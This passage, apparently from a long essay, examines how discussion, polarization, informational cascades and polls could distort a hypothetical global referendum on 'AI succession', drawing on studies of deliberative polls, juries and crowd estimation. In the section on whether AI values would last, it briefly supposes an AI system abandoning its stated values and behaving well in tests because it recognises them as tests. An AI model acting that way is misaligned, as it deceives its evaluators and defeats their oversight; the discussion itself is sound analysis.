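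The organisers seated people at random, so some tables happened to be more conservative than others. The researchers could therefore measure how people at a table influenced one another, without the usual problem that people choose companions who resemble them. People of all political leanings tended to move toward the views of those around them. Under Sunstein's law, conservatives at conservative tables should have moved especially far to the right, and liberals at liberal tables especially far to the left, but people who already agreed with their table showed no extra shift. A similar event on health care in California in 2007 gave the same result.

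The experiment did find that people at the same table changed their minds together on particular proposals, and the relationship was strong even after the researchers allowed for left-right ideology. The researchers interpret this as persuasion, partly because participants who found the discussion informative were more willing to accept policies from the other side. They also argue that conformity doesn't explain it, since people filled in the final questionnaire privately. The Colorado results weaken this argument, because anonymous opinions shifted there too. Privacy makes it more likely that people reported their real opinions, but they could still have formed those opinions for bad reasons.

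Caluwaerts and colleagues reviewed 80 studies, of which 29 found that discussion increased polarization and 31 found a reduction. The results varied with how researchers set up the groups, as the table shows. The remaining studies in each row were inconclusive.

| Discussion groups | Number of studies | More polarization (per cent) | Less polarization (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 11 | 64 | 27 |
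| Mixed | 42 | 26 | 55 |
| With a facilitator | 46 | 24 | 52 |
| Without a facilitator | 25 | 56 | 16 |
| Face to face | 51 | 31 | 41 |
| Online | 14 | 43 | 36 |

Organised deliberation appears to polarize groups less than ordinary talk, but it is hard to say which feature is responsible. Of the studies in political science journals, 59 per cent found less polarization, against 16 per cent of those in social psychology journals. Political scientists tend to combine mixed groups, briefings and facilitators, while social psychologists often study short discussions among a few people solving a puzzle. Caluwaerts and colleagues suggest that researchers in each field may also be more likely to publish the results their peers expect, and that facilitators may reduce polarization by conveying what the experimenters hope to see.

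Counting studies also gives a classroom discussion the same weight as a large citizens' assembly. And 71 of the 80 studies measured opinions immediately after the discussion, so they provide little evidence of what people would think on a polling day several weeks later.

### Changing places or moving together

Two groups can have the same average opinion and the same spread after a discussion even if their members' views changed in very different ways. Everyone in one group may have moved toward the middle, while in the other some supporters may have become opponents and some opponents may have become supporters. Goyal and colleagues use Kendall's rank correlation (τ) to distinguish these cases. In their study of Meta's two online forums, deliberators changed places in the ranking of opinions more than control groups did.

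To calculate τ, one checks for every pair of participants whether the one who supported a proposal more strongly before the discussion still does afterwards. τ is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. It is 1 if no pair swapped and 0 if half did. In all four discussions in this section's first table, τ is 1 because the five people stay in the same order.

On a typical question in the 2022 forum, τ was 0.248 among deliberators and 0.296 in the control group, whose members only answered the survey twice. So about 38 per cent of pairs of deliberators swapped places, compared with 35 per cent of control pairs. In 2023 the figures were about 34 and 31 per cent. The difference is small, but it appeared on nearly every question, so it is unlikely to be chance. Most of the swapping would apparently have happened without deliberation, through second thoughts or careless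 answers.

Opinions in the control groups became less spread out on 97 per cent of questions in 2022 and 98 per cent in 2023, compared with 61 per cent and 91 per cent among deliberators. This convergence mostly occurs when people answer the same questions again, so surveying only the deliberators would have made it look like an effect of discussion. On some issues, discussion seems to have preserved or increased disagreement.

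This casts doubt on even the small homogenization in the 21 deliberative polls, because Luskin and colleagues compared their figures with zero rather than with a control group. In the 2022 control group, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) typically fell by 6.8 per cent. If a discussion group started with a standard deviation of 0.245, which Luskin and colleagues call middling, the same percentage fall in variance would lower the standard deviation by about 0.008, more than half of the 0.013 drop they found.

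However, a low τ is only weak evidence against correlated errors, because the statistic ignores any movement that everyone shares. Suppose a discussion thoroughly reshuffles people's views, and a misleading film then adds one point to everyone's support for AI succession. The film could change the result of the vote without changing τ. Conversely, a τ of 1 is compatible with perfect judgment if everyone learned the same relevant fact and responded to it equally.

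### Errors within a group and errors across a country

When members of a discussion group change their minds together, their errors become correlated, but this hardly affects a national vote if each group errs independently of the others. Suppose ten million voters deliberate in groups of ten, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within groups and none between groups. The share of correct votes is then about as predictable as with 2.7 million independent voters. If average competence is 0.55, the majority is still practically certain to be right. In the shared-signal model, by contrast, a correlation of only 0.12 limited majority accuracy to 0.7 because it linked every voter to every other.

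The important question for a referendum is therefore whether separate groups err in the same direction. One large experiment suggests that they can. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports on more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in total, that decided how much money to award. The juries systematically awarded more than their median member had favoured before discussion. They shifted in the same direction even though they had not influenced one another. The researchers think this happened because arguments for higher awards have an advantage in discussion over arguments for lower ones, which they call a "rhetorical asymmetry".

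A similar asymmetry could push millions of separate groups toward the same answer on AI succession. It is hard to guess which answer. Supporters of "no" have the vivid argument that humanity might not survive, but supporters of "yes" can accuse their opponents of prejudice against other kinds of minds, and people may find that embarrassing to rebut. Adding more groups would not cancel the advantage, whichever side had it.

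Group polarization could also move many groups the same way, because random groups tend to share the country's initial lean. Suppose 60 per cent of voters lean toward "yes", and organisers assign all voters at random to groups of 13, about the size of those in the Dallas deliberative poll. Then about 77 per cent of groups start with a majority for "yes". In the extreme case where every group unanimously adopts its initial majority's view, "yes" wins about 77 per cent of the national vote.

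If discussion polarizes a group so strongly that a narrow majority for "yes" grows past two-thirds, the outcome stays the same under a simple majority rule but changes from defeat to victory under a two-thirds rule. The higher threshold is meant to guard against a mistaken "yes" that most people only weakly support, and polarization could carry the vote past it without anyone learning anything new. Real groups are much less extreme than this, and in deliberative polls they moderate slightly more often than they polarize. Still, it would be a mistake to treat a large majority after discussion as if each person in it had reached the same view independently.

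### Which groups would a debate on AI succession produce?

To get mixed groups, organisers could assign people at random, using video meetings to draw from the whole country. But random groups are only as mixed as the population. If 10 per cent of voters supported succession, about a quarter of groups of 13 would have no supporters and more than a third would have exactly one. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 3.7 per cent of people wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf. If support for succession were that rare, about 61 per cent of groups would have no supporters.

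Most groups would then be like-minded on the question they had to discuss, even if their members differed in age, income and party. A briefing could supply the missing arguments, though perhaps less persuasively than someone who believes them. Lindell describes a Finnish study of discussions about immigration in which opinions became more anti-immigrant. The researchers identified the low number of immigrants in the groups as one important reason.

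One remedy is to choose group members for the range of their views rather than in proportion to public support. Lindell quotes the political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, who argue that every point of view from which people might criticise a policy should be present, regardless of how many people hold it. If a tenth of voters supported succession, organisers could place at least one supporter in every group of 13. If only 3.7 per cent did, fewer than half the groups could include one. The drawback is that a single person would have to speak for a whole side, and a poor speaker could discredit it.

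Meetings organised by town or workplace would be cheaper and more familiar, but they would repeat some of the conditions in Colorado. The informal debate around any referendum would too, since friends mostly agree already. In most places such conversations would strengthen opposition to succession, though they might strengthen support among some technologists in San Francisco. Sunstein would expect opinions to become most extreme at events like the invitation-only symposium on worthy successors, because they bring together people who already take the idea seriously.

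Those enclaves would add few votes, since their members would mostly vote "yes" anyway. They could have more effect by producing committed campaigners with well-rehearsed arguments. How a minority is spread across groups can also affect the result. Suppose 42 per cent of voters lean toward "yes" and make up six of the ten members in 70 per cent of the groups and none in the rest. If every group followed its majority, "yes" would win 70 per cent of the vote. Random assignment makes this pattern practically impossible in a large electorate, which is a good reason to use it rather than let campaigners decide who meets whom.

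## Informational cascades and herding before a vote

A voter who learns that most of her colleagues favour "no" may change her mind for that reason alone, without hearing any argument. Herding is any convergence on what others say or do, whether or not it is rational. An informational cascade is a form of herding in which each person has good reason to ignore her own information and copy those before her. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how a long line of sensible people can copy a mistake.

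### The cascade model, one voter at a time

In the model, people choose between two options in a fixed order. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not the reasons for them. She also has a private signal, which points to the right option with probability *p*, independently of everyone else's. She picks the option that looks more likely to be right, and tosses a coin if the two look equally likely. For example, people might declare one after another whether they are for or against AI succession, with *p* equal to 0.6.

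The first voter knows only her own signal, so her declaration reveals it. The second voter agrees with her if his signal matches hers. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If the first two voters both say "yes", the third can infer that the first signal favoured "yes" and that the second probably did too. Given those two declarations, "yes" has a 63 per cent chance of being right. If her own signal favours "no", the chance falls to 53 per cent, which is still above half, so she says "yes". If her signal favours "yes", the chance rises to 72 per cent and she says the same. The fourth voter therefore learns nothing from her declaration. He and everyone after him are in the same position she was in, so however many people say "yes", the first two declarations remain the only evidence.

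If the first two voters disagree, their declarations cancel out and the third voter starts afresh. After two voters, the paper's equations give a probability of *p*(*p* + 1)/2, or 0.48, that a correct cascade has begun; (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2, or 0.28, that a wrong one has begun; and 0.24 that neither has. Each further pair of voters faces the same odds, so after ten people the chance that no cascade has begun is less than 0.1 per cent. In the long run, 63.2 per cent of cascades settle on the right option and 36.8 per cent on the wrong one.

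The table compares a cascade with a majority of 101 people who choose without seeing one another's choices.

| Accuracy of each signal (per cent) | Cascade ends on the right option (per cent) | Majority of 101 independent voters is right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 57 | 84 |
| 60 | 63 | 98 |
| 75 | 81 | over 99.9 |
| 90 | 94 | over 99.9 |

The exact figures depend on how people break ties. If undecided voters followed their own signals instead of tossing a coin, 69 per cent of cascades would end on the right option when *p* is 0.6, which is better but still far below 98 per cent.

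Copying is reasonable for each person in the line, because someone who copies is right 63 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent if she relied on her own signal. But the group loses almost all the information its later members have. The result resembles the shared-signal model when every voter follows the signal, except that the shared source is whoever happened to speak first.

### Why reasons can break a cascade

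Listeners cannot tell from a bare "yes" whether the speaker had evidence for it. Suppose the third voter says "yes" but adds that her own evidence pointed to "no" and that she is deferring to the other two. If the fourth voter's signal also favours "no", he puts the chance that "yes" is right at 43 per cent and says "no" instead of following the others.

If everyone reports their signal, the evidence keeps accumulating. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a long enough run of contrary signals will then reverse people's choices, however many had agreed before. Stating a probability can reveal a signal just as well as giving a reason. For example, a third voter reveals a "no" signal by saying "53 per cent" and a "yes" signal by saying "72 per cent". Pollsters therefore learn more by asking people how likely they think succession is to go well than by asking only how they will vote.

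New public evidence can also break a cascade, because a cascade rests on so little evidence. With *p* at 0.75, 81 per cent of lines of 1,000 people end in the correct cascade. That figure rises to 86 per cent if an average of one extra signal becomes public along the way, and to 98 per cent with ten. But weak evidence that comes out before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early choices less revealing. An AI company's ambiguous test result might therefore do more harm on the first day of a campaign than in the middle.

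The model assumes that people report their private signals truthfully. Bikhchandani and colleagues concentrate on actions partly because actions may be more credible than words. A campaigner can easily pretend to have started out on the other side, and someone can just as easily present a newspaper's argument as her own finding. Reasons break a cascade only if they add evidence that the earlier choices did not already reflect.

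### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in an experiment published in 1997. Participants guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each heard the earlier guesses and privately saw one ball from the urn, a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made copying rational. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the result and observed substantial cascades when they rewarded people for matching what others said.

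Still, people copy less than the model predicts. Weizsacker (2008), in *Do we follow others when we should?*, pooled data from 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above two to one, whereas a rational participant would do so at any odds above even. When following others was the better choice, participants earned only 53 per cent of what they could have, little more than guessing would have earned them.

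Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsacker's *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, think his results make people look worse than they are. Weizsacker estimated how reliable the signals were from the draws that happened to occur, although the experimenters had told participants the true reliability. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true values and a largely identical data set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. They found that participants who should have contradicted their own signal did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in Weizsacker's analysis. Participants who should have trusted their signal did so 92 per cent of the time. People were therefore more likely to err when they should have deferred to others than when they should have trusted themselves.

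This stubbornness helps other voters. In the worked example, a third voter who trusts her "no" signal instead of copying lowers her chance of being right from 53 to 47 per cent, but later voters may learn something from her choice. An electorate of people who slightly overrate their own judgment would lose less information than one made up of perfectly rational voters.

Another, more worrying departure from the model is that people with much better information may follow a cascade. In theory they should ignore it, since it rests on only a few signals. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008) tested this by having poorly informed participants guess in sequence while better-informed ones watched before guessing themselves. In the version published in 2010, better-informed participants whose signal contradicted the cascade went against it only about a third of the time, and only 15 per cent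 of the time after five or more identical guesses. They seem to have counted each copied guess as further evidence. If voters do the same, a mistaken consensus could be much harder to break than Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest.

### Does seeing other people's estimates make a group less accurate?

In most other experiments on social influence, participants estimate a number, and researchers compare the group's average with the truth. The results appear to conflict.

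In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about such things as Switzerland's population density and the number of murders there in 2006. The students took part in sessions of twelve and answered each question five times. On two questions they saw nobody else's answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw every individual estimate. They were paid only for accuracy, not for conforming.

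The estimates converged strongly when students saw one another's answers, but their collective error did not fall significantly. Students nevertheless became more confident. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range of estimates instead of the middle, so the range would have misled an outsider who used it as a guide.

The paper's title overstates this result. Social influence did not make the groups' collective estimates worse, and their error fell slightly, especially when students saw only the average. But agreement among the students became a less reliable sign of accuracy.

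Lorenz and colleagues cite a theorem that explains how opinions can converge without any collective gain. With squared errors, the error of the group's average equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people guess 60, 70, 90, 140 and 165. Their average is 105. After seeing one another's guesses, they revise them to 102, 104, 105, 106 and 108. Each person is now closer to the truth, but the average is still 105, so diversity has shrunk exactly as much as the average individual error.

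A group's vote can become wrong even if its average guess doesn't change. If the five people had voted on whether the number they were guessing was above 101, three would have correctly said no at the start, but all five would have said yes after revising their guesses. Findings about averages therefore don't transfer directly to a referendum, where only the number of votes for each option counts.

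Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They recruited 1,360 people online for estimation tasks such as guessing how many sweets were in a jar. Participants answered alone and then revised twice. In decentralized networks, each person saw the average guess of an equal number of others. In centralized networks, one person's guess influenced everybody. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers. In the decentralized networks, social influence reliably made the group's average more accurate.

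The improvement occurs if people with worse guesses revise them more. Imagine that the truth is 100 and two people guess 100 and 140, an average of 120. If each moves halfway toward the average, the average stays at 120. But if the accurate person moves only a tenth of the way, to 102, while the other moves halfway, to 130, the average falls to 116. People who know something tend to revise their guesses less, which gives their knowledge more weight. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this tendency by accounting for how strongly each person resists influence when combining the estimates.

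In a 2018 experiment by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, 5,180 people at a live event answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone, then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers, and finally answered alone again. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers. This is the best experimental evidence that many brief discussions can improve a crowd's judgment.

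Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, had people take turns choosing between two answers, which is closer to a vote. Some could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer, and others could not. Those who could see the tally were individually more accurate, but their majorities were wrong more often. In longer sequences run online, groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities persisted on difficult ones.

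### What decides whether influence helps

The disagreement shrinks when one compares who influenced whom. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) identifies centralization as the main network property that governs the wisdom of crowds. Errors in opposite directions can still cancel out if everyone has about the same influence, but if one person influences everybody, the outcome depends on that person. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) found this dependence in the centralized groups. Suppose the truth is 100, a large group's average guess is 120, and everyone moves halfway toward one central person's guess. The average improves to 105 if she guesses 90 but worsens to 130 if she guesses 140.

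A central person is not always a disadvantage. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralization depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. A possible reason appears in the Zurich data, where most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, so the simple average for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. The average was more accurate than individual first estimates in only 21.3 per cent of cases, so in a group like this, copying one student at random would usually be better than adopting the average.

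It also matters whether the people who hold firm know the answer. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports tests of a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, learn how others answered and then reconsider. Group accuracy depended heavily on how tricky a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. On a tricky question, the people who hold firm may be mistaken, in which case the mechanism that helped Becker and colleagues' groups would pull the average away from the truth. Succession could easily be a tricky question, because a person can be quite sure that a machine does, or does not, have feelings.

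Much of the remaining difference comes from when participants learned what others thought. Becker's and Navajas's participants first answered privately, so everyone's initial judgment entered the process. Frey and van de Rijt's participants chose after seeing the tally, so some of their private judgments never reached the group.

### Polls, endorsements and public commitments

The referendum itself cannot start a cascade if voters choose in secret and nobody learns the count until voting has ended. In a worldwide vote, every country would have to withhold its results until the last one had finished voting. In American presidential primaries, early results can influence later voters. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Jimmy Carter, a little-known candidate in 1976 who focused on the early Iowa caucus and gained momentum from his success there. Southern states later moved their primaries to a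 single date, "Super Tuesday", partly to avoid the effects of voting in sequence.

People form their opinions in sequence before a secret ballot, and polls let them see the opinions others have already formed. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite research by Larry Bartels in which favourable poll results led people to rate a candidate more highly. Not wanting to waste a vote could explain why people switch to a front-runner, but not why they rate the candidate more highly. The finding is therefore relevant to a two-option referendum, where nobody needs to vote tactically.

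A poll before the vote can make individual voters more accurate without improving the result. If a poll surveys 1,000 people who have thought about succession independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time, about 600 of them will choose the right option, so a voter who follows the poll is almost certain to be right. But under simple majority rule, the country would have chosen that option anyway. If people are right only 45 per cent of the time, the wrong option leads in the poll, and herding increases its lead.

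Like polarization, herding can carry "yes" past a two-thirds threshold. If 60 per cent of voters favour "yes" and a published poll leads one in five of the rest to switch, "yes" rises to 68 per cent.

Later polls are less informative than the first, because their respondents have seen the earlier results. Ten surveys with "no" ahead may contain little more evidence than one. If voters are like the participants who gave copied guesses too much weight, they will find the tenth survey more convincing than the first. They may also stop investigating. In a model by Bikhchandani and colleagues in which people could buy information, they stopped buying it once a cascade began. Since "no" would probably start far ahead, a poll published before any deliberation could persuade many voters that there was nothing to study.

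Endorsements concentrate influence much more than polls do. In the cascade model, if the best-informed person speaks first, everyone else follows, and the group is only as accurate as that person. A tiny difference in expertise can decide whether this happens. If everyone else's signal is right 60 per cent of the time and the first speaker's is right 61 per cent of the time, everyone copies her and is right 61 per cent of the time. If hers is right only 59 per cent of the time, the second speaker relies on his own signal, which reveals more information, and the group eventually settles on the right option about 66 per cent of the time. A famous scientist who declares early for or against succession could keep her colleagues from voicing doubts, and voters might then mistake twenty endorsements for twenty separate judgments.

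Committed groups can have a similar effect without any special expertise. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* (2025) describes an experiment by Centola and others in which groups of 20 to 30 people had settled on a name for an image. A committed minority of about 20 per cent could overturn the established name. But participants in a naming task want to agree with one another, and voters on succession don't need to. The experiment shows that a determined minority can change a convention, but not that it can change people's judgment of a fact.

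### Recording private judgments before discussion

The easiest remedy is to have people write down what they think before they hear from anyone else. In the cascade model, if the first 101 people choose without seeing one another's choices and organisers then publish the tally, everyone after them can follow a majority that is right 98 per cent of the time instead of 63.

Deliberative polls already begin with a private questionnaire. Before a vote on succession, organisers could also ask participants for a probability and their main reason, and keep the answers sealed until the discussions end. Specialists on machine consciousness could similarly submit written judgments, which organisers would publish all at once so that no specialist could defer to the most eminent. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest a similar precaution in medicine, where a doctor giving a second opinion would not be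 told the first.

Recording judgments privately does not make them independent if everyone has been reading the same news. It could also make some people more stubborn. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports tests in which the people who learned most were those who had admitted to being undecided. Forcing everyone to choose "yes" or "no" might turn open-minded participants into committed ones, so the form should let them answer "don't know".

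If the tally changes greatly between the sealed forms and the final vote, something in the discussion has moved people, perhaps a good argument or a confident speaker. The stated reasons would help to tell which, and a large change would be a good reason to look more closely before acting on a "yes".

### Keeping groups separate

Bikhchandani and colleagues also suggest keeping groups apart and combining them later, so that people can learn from several cascades instead of one. With *p* at 0.6, a single line of voters settles on the right option 63 per cent of the time. If 101 separate lines each form a cascade, the majority of the lines is right more than 99 per cent of the time, because the lines make their mistakes independently, even though each line is no more reliable than before.

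Navajas's results support this idea, though for questions very different from succession. His groups estimated quantities, and he averaged their answers. Averaging lets a group that guesses too high offset one that guesses too low, which a count of "yes" and "no" verdicts cannot do. Groups of five could instead estimate the probability that AI systems have experiences, or that humans would survive a handover. Organisers could publish the average for voters to use as they liked, and each person would still have one vote.

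If every group follows the same polls and discusses the same celebrity endorsement, the groups are not really separate and in effect form one line again. Groups can also err in the same direction without any contact, as the mock juries did when they raised their awards.

### Limits on publishing polls

Some countries restrict polls before elections, such as Italy, which bans their publication during the last fifteen days. Such a ban would stop a late surge toward the leading side, but it would come after early polls had already discouraged people from thinking about succession at all. A ban from the start of the campaign until the end of organised deliberation would address the problem better.

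The main objection is that voters would look for other signs of what people think, such as crowds, online posts, endorsements and private surveys that campaigns commission and leak when the results are flattering. Most of these give a few people far more influence than a poll does. In a properly drawn sample each respondent counts once, which makes a published poll one of the least centralized forms of social influence available. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found that seeing an average improved people's estimates about as much as seeing every individual answer, so summarizing opinions is not harmful in itself.

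A better rule might require pollsters to report the reasons people give and how confident they are, and to separate the results for respondents who had seen an earlier poll from the results for those who had not. A reader who learned that 70 per cent opposed succession, but that most of them had barely considered it and were following the general view, would have much less reason to copy them.

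## Deliberation when no answer can be shown to be right

A voter with a good argument can stop others from copying a mistake only if they can see that the argument is good. A group member who works out that 17 times 23 is 391 can show the others each step and they will agree, but if she is convinced that a machine can suffer, she may have no comparable way to demonstrate it.

Psychologists call this difference demonstrability, the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show others that it is right. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for it. The group must share a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, for settling the question. It must have enough information to reach the answer within that system. Members who are wrong must understand the system well enough to recognise the right answer when they hear it. Members who are right must have the ability,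 motivation and time to explain it.

### When one correct member is enough

Laughlin and Ellis gave groups of students mathematical problems and found that a group usually adopted the right answer if even one member had it. In an earlier study of verbal analogies, where the answer is harder to prove, Laughlin and John Adamopoulos found that a correct member usually needed one supporter to persuade the group. On matters of judgment or taste, the side that starts with a majority usually prevails.

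These differences greatly affect how often groups are right. The table assumes groups of five people who form their first opinions independently.

| Correct members needed to win the group over | Groups right if each member starts with a 30 per cent chance of being right (per cent) | Groups right if each member starts with a 60 per cent chance (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83 | 99 |
| Two | 47 | 91 |
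| Three (a majority) | 16 | 68 |

When most people would get a question wrong on their own, discussion leads most groups to the right answer if that answer can be proved. If the initial majority prevails instead, groups are wrong even more often than individuals.

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) tested groups on a logic puzzle that most people fail. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". If the cards show E, K, 4 and 7, the answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Only 9 per cent of people working alone solved the puzzle, but 75 per cent of groups of five or six did. At the success rate of people working alone, only about two groups in five would have started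 with a member who had the right answer, so some groups probably worked it out together.

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries. When the first ballot produced a majority, that side won in roughly nine cases out of ten. This does not prove that the discussions were useless, since the majority may usually have been right. But a lone juror with the right answer was evidently much less likely to win over the group than a lone student with the right answer to an arithmetic problem.

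When no answer can be shown to be right, a rule about the burden of proof can partly make up for that. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr (1988) found that mock juries that started evenly divided tended to acquit if they had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The tendency disappeared when jurors only had to decide which side had the better evidence. It is easier to show that a doubt is reasonable than to show that a defendant is innocent. If voters agreed that a "yes" to AI succession required proof beyond reasonable doubt, opponents would have the same advantage, whether or not "no" was right.

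How correct members win others over is less certain. Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, point out that few researchers have watched groups directly, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions. Something that only looks like a demonstration can also convince a group. If an AI system gives a vivid and consistent account of its own pain, one person who finds this conclusive may convert a whole group, as a correct student does with a proof.

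### Three questions inside one ballot

Before voting on AI succession, a careful voter would want to know whether the AI systems would be conscious and whether their values would last. If humans were likely to die out, she would also have to decide whether the flourishing of AI systems could outweigh that loss.

The question about consciousness fails Laughlin and Ellis's first condition because specialists don't agree on a theory that could settle it. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information that it makes available to many of its parts at once, which a computer might do. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. Voters could settle smaller questions, such as how a machine's developers trained it, and even agree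 about every detail of its design, but still disagree about whether it feels anything.

Whether the systems' values would last is more demonstrable, though mainly if the answer is no. A single well-documented case of an AI system abandoning its stated values shows that such values can fail, but no series of successful tests shows that they never will. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. If each test corresponds to a year in power, a system with a 0.3 per cent chance of abandoning its values each year would have about a 95 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years. A capable system might also behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests.

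How much humanity is worth compared with its successors is the hardest of the three to demonstrate. People can show that an argument about it is inconsistent. Someone who says that only the amount of happiness matters, but would refuse to replace her own children with happier ones, has to give up one of these views or explain the difference. But logic alone does not determine which view she should give up, and two people with consistent but opposed values may have no mistake to correct.

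Discussion could still correct mistakes in how voters combine their answers. Suppose a voter would support succession only if all three answers were favourable, and she gives each a 70 per cent chance, independently of the others. The chance that all three are favourable is only about 34 per cent. Another participant can show her this by multiplication, even though nobody can show that any of her three estimates is right.

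Groups face a related problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Three voters might each support the proposal only if they accept favourable answers to all three questions. One doubts only that the systems would be conscious, another that their values would last, and the third that anything could outweigh human extinction. Two of the three accept each favourable answer, but all three vote "no". If an assembly voted on the questions separately, it would appear to support a proposal that all its members reject.

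### Can a diverse group do without experts?

Few people have studied any of these questions, but Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who proposed a global assembly on AI, gives a reason in *Democratic Reason* (2013) not to leave them to those few. She argues that a large and inclusive group can be expected to decide better than a small group of the most able, because a group's success depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able they are. Nobody can know in advance which way of thinking a political problem will require, so including everyone, or a large random sample, is the simplest way to make sure that somebody has it.

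Her argument relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who in 2004 simulated groups searching for the best solution to a problem. They arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem-solver followed one of 1,320 possible rules, each a sequence of three different numbers from 1 to 12. One with the rule 2, 5, 9 looked two places ahead, then five, then nine, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three was higher.

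Hong and Page ranked the problem-solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the best ten with a team of ten chosen at random. Members took turns, each starting from where the last one had stopped, until nobody could improve the result. The best team averaged about 92.6 and the random team about 94.5. The best problem-solvers had similar rules and tended to get stuck in the same places, whereas a random team usually included someone who could still improve the result.

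In this model, everybody sees the same value at each point, so everybody recognises a better solution as soon as someone finds it. Landemore illustrates her argument with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, where this is also true. One juror notices that a witness has marks on her nose from wearing glasses. The others immediately see that she was probably not wearing them when she looked out of her window at night and thought she saw the murder.

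Without this ability, diversity loses its advantage. Suppose a group compares "yes" and "no" each time a member proposes one or the other, and picks the better option with probability *r* each time. Its final choice is right with probability *r*, no matter how many comparisons came before. If *r* is 0.55, the group is right 55 per cent of the time, even after hearing a thousand diverse speakers. The speakers could help more by offering arguments that raised *r*, but people would have to recognise those arguments as good.

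A referendum also gives the group little to search for, since both options are already on the ballot. Diversity may be more useful before anyone writes the ballot question, when a varied assembly could think of alternatives to immediate succession, such as a trial that humans could end. Recognising that a reversible plan is safer than an irreversible one takes less expertise than assessing a theory of consciousness.

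Hong and Page published their simulation with a theorem that, under certain conditions, a large enough team chosen at random will almost certainly beat an equally large team of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that the theorem is close to trivial, because its conditions guarantee that somebody in the population can improve on the result whenever the search gets stuck. A large enough random team will include all the people it needs, while the "best" team consists of copies of the single best individual, who sometimes gets stuck. She also argued that the simulation demonstrated the benefits of randomness, not of diversity.

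Daniel Kuehn (2017) replied that Thompson's objections do not defeat Landemore's use of the theorem. Daniel Singer (2019) ran further simulations and concluded that diversity does explain the random teams' success. But Singer, Patrick Grim and others found that the result depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page assigned values at random, so success on one problem does little to predict success on another. On smoother problems, where skill carries over, teams of the best performers can outperform random ones. Skill at problems people have solved before may not carry over to questions about machine consciousness, which would favour Landemore. But all these models assume that everyone can tell which of two solutions is better, the assumption a vote on succession would be least likely to satisfy.

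### Four months of argument about extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the nearest thing to a test of deliberation about AI succession. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants debated how likely AI and other dangers were to wipe out humanity. They were asked only how likely a catastrophe was, not whether anything could compensate for one. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and the others were "superforecasters", people who had proved unusually accurate on short-range political and economic questions.

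In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described the four stages of the tournament the institute organised. Participants first made forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members argued and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words, and cash prizes went to those whose teammates found their explanations most useful.

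The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. Except in the row for all causes, the specialists are experts on the danger in question.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (per cent) | Specialists (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction: first forecast | 0.5 | 6 |
| AI causes human extinction: final forecast | 0.38 | 3 |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2 | 12 |
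| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.07 | 0.5 |
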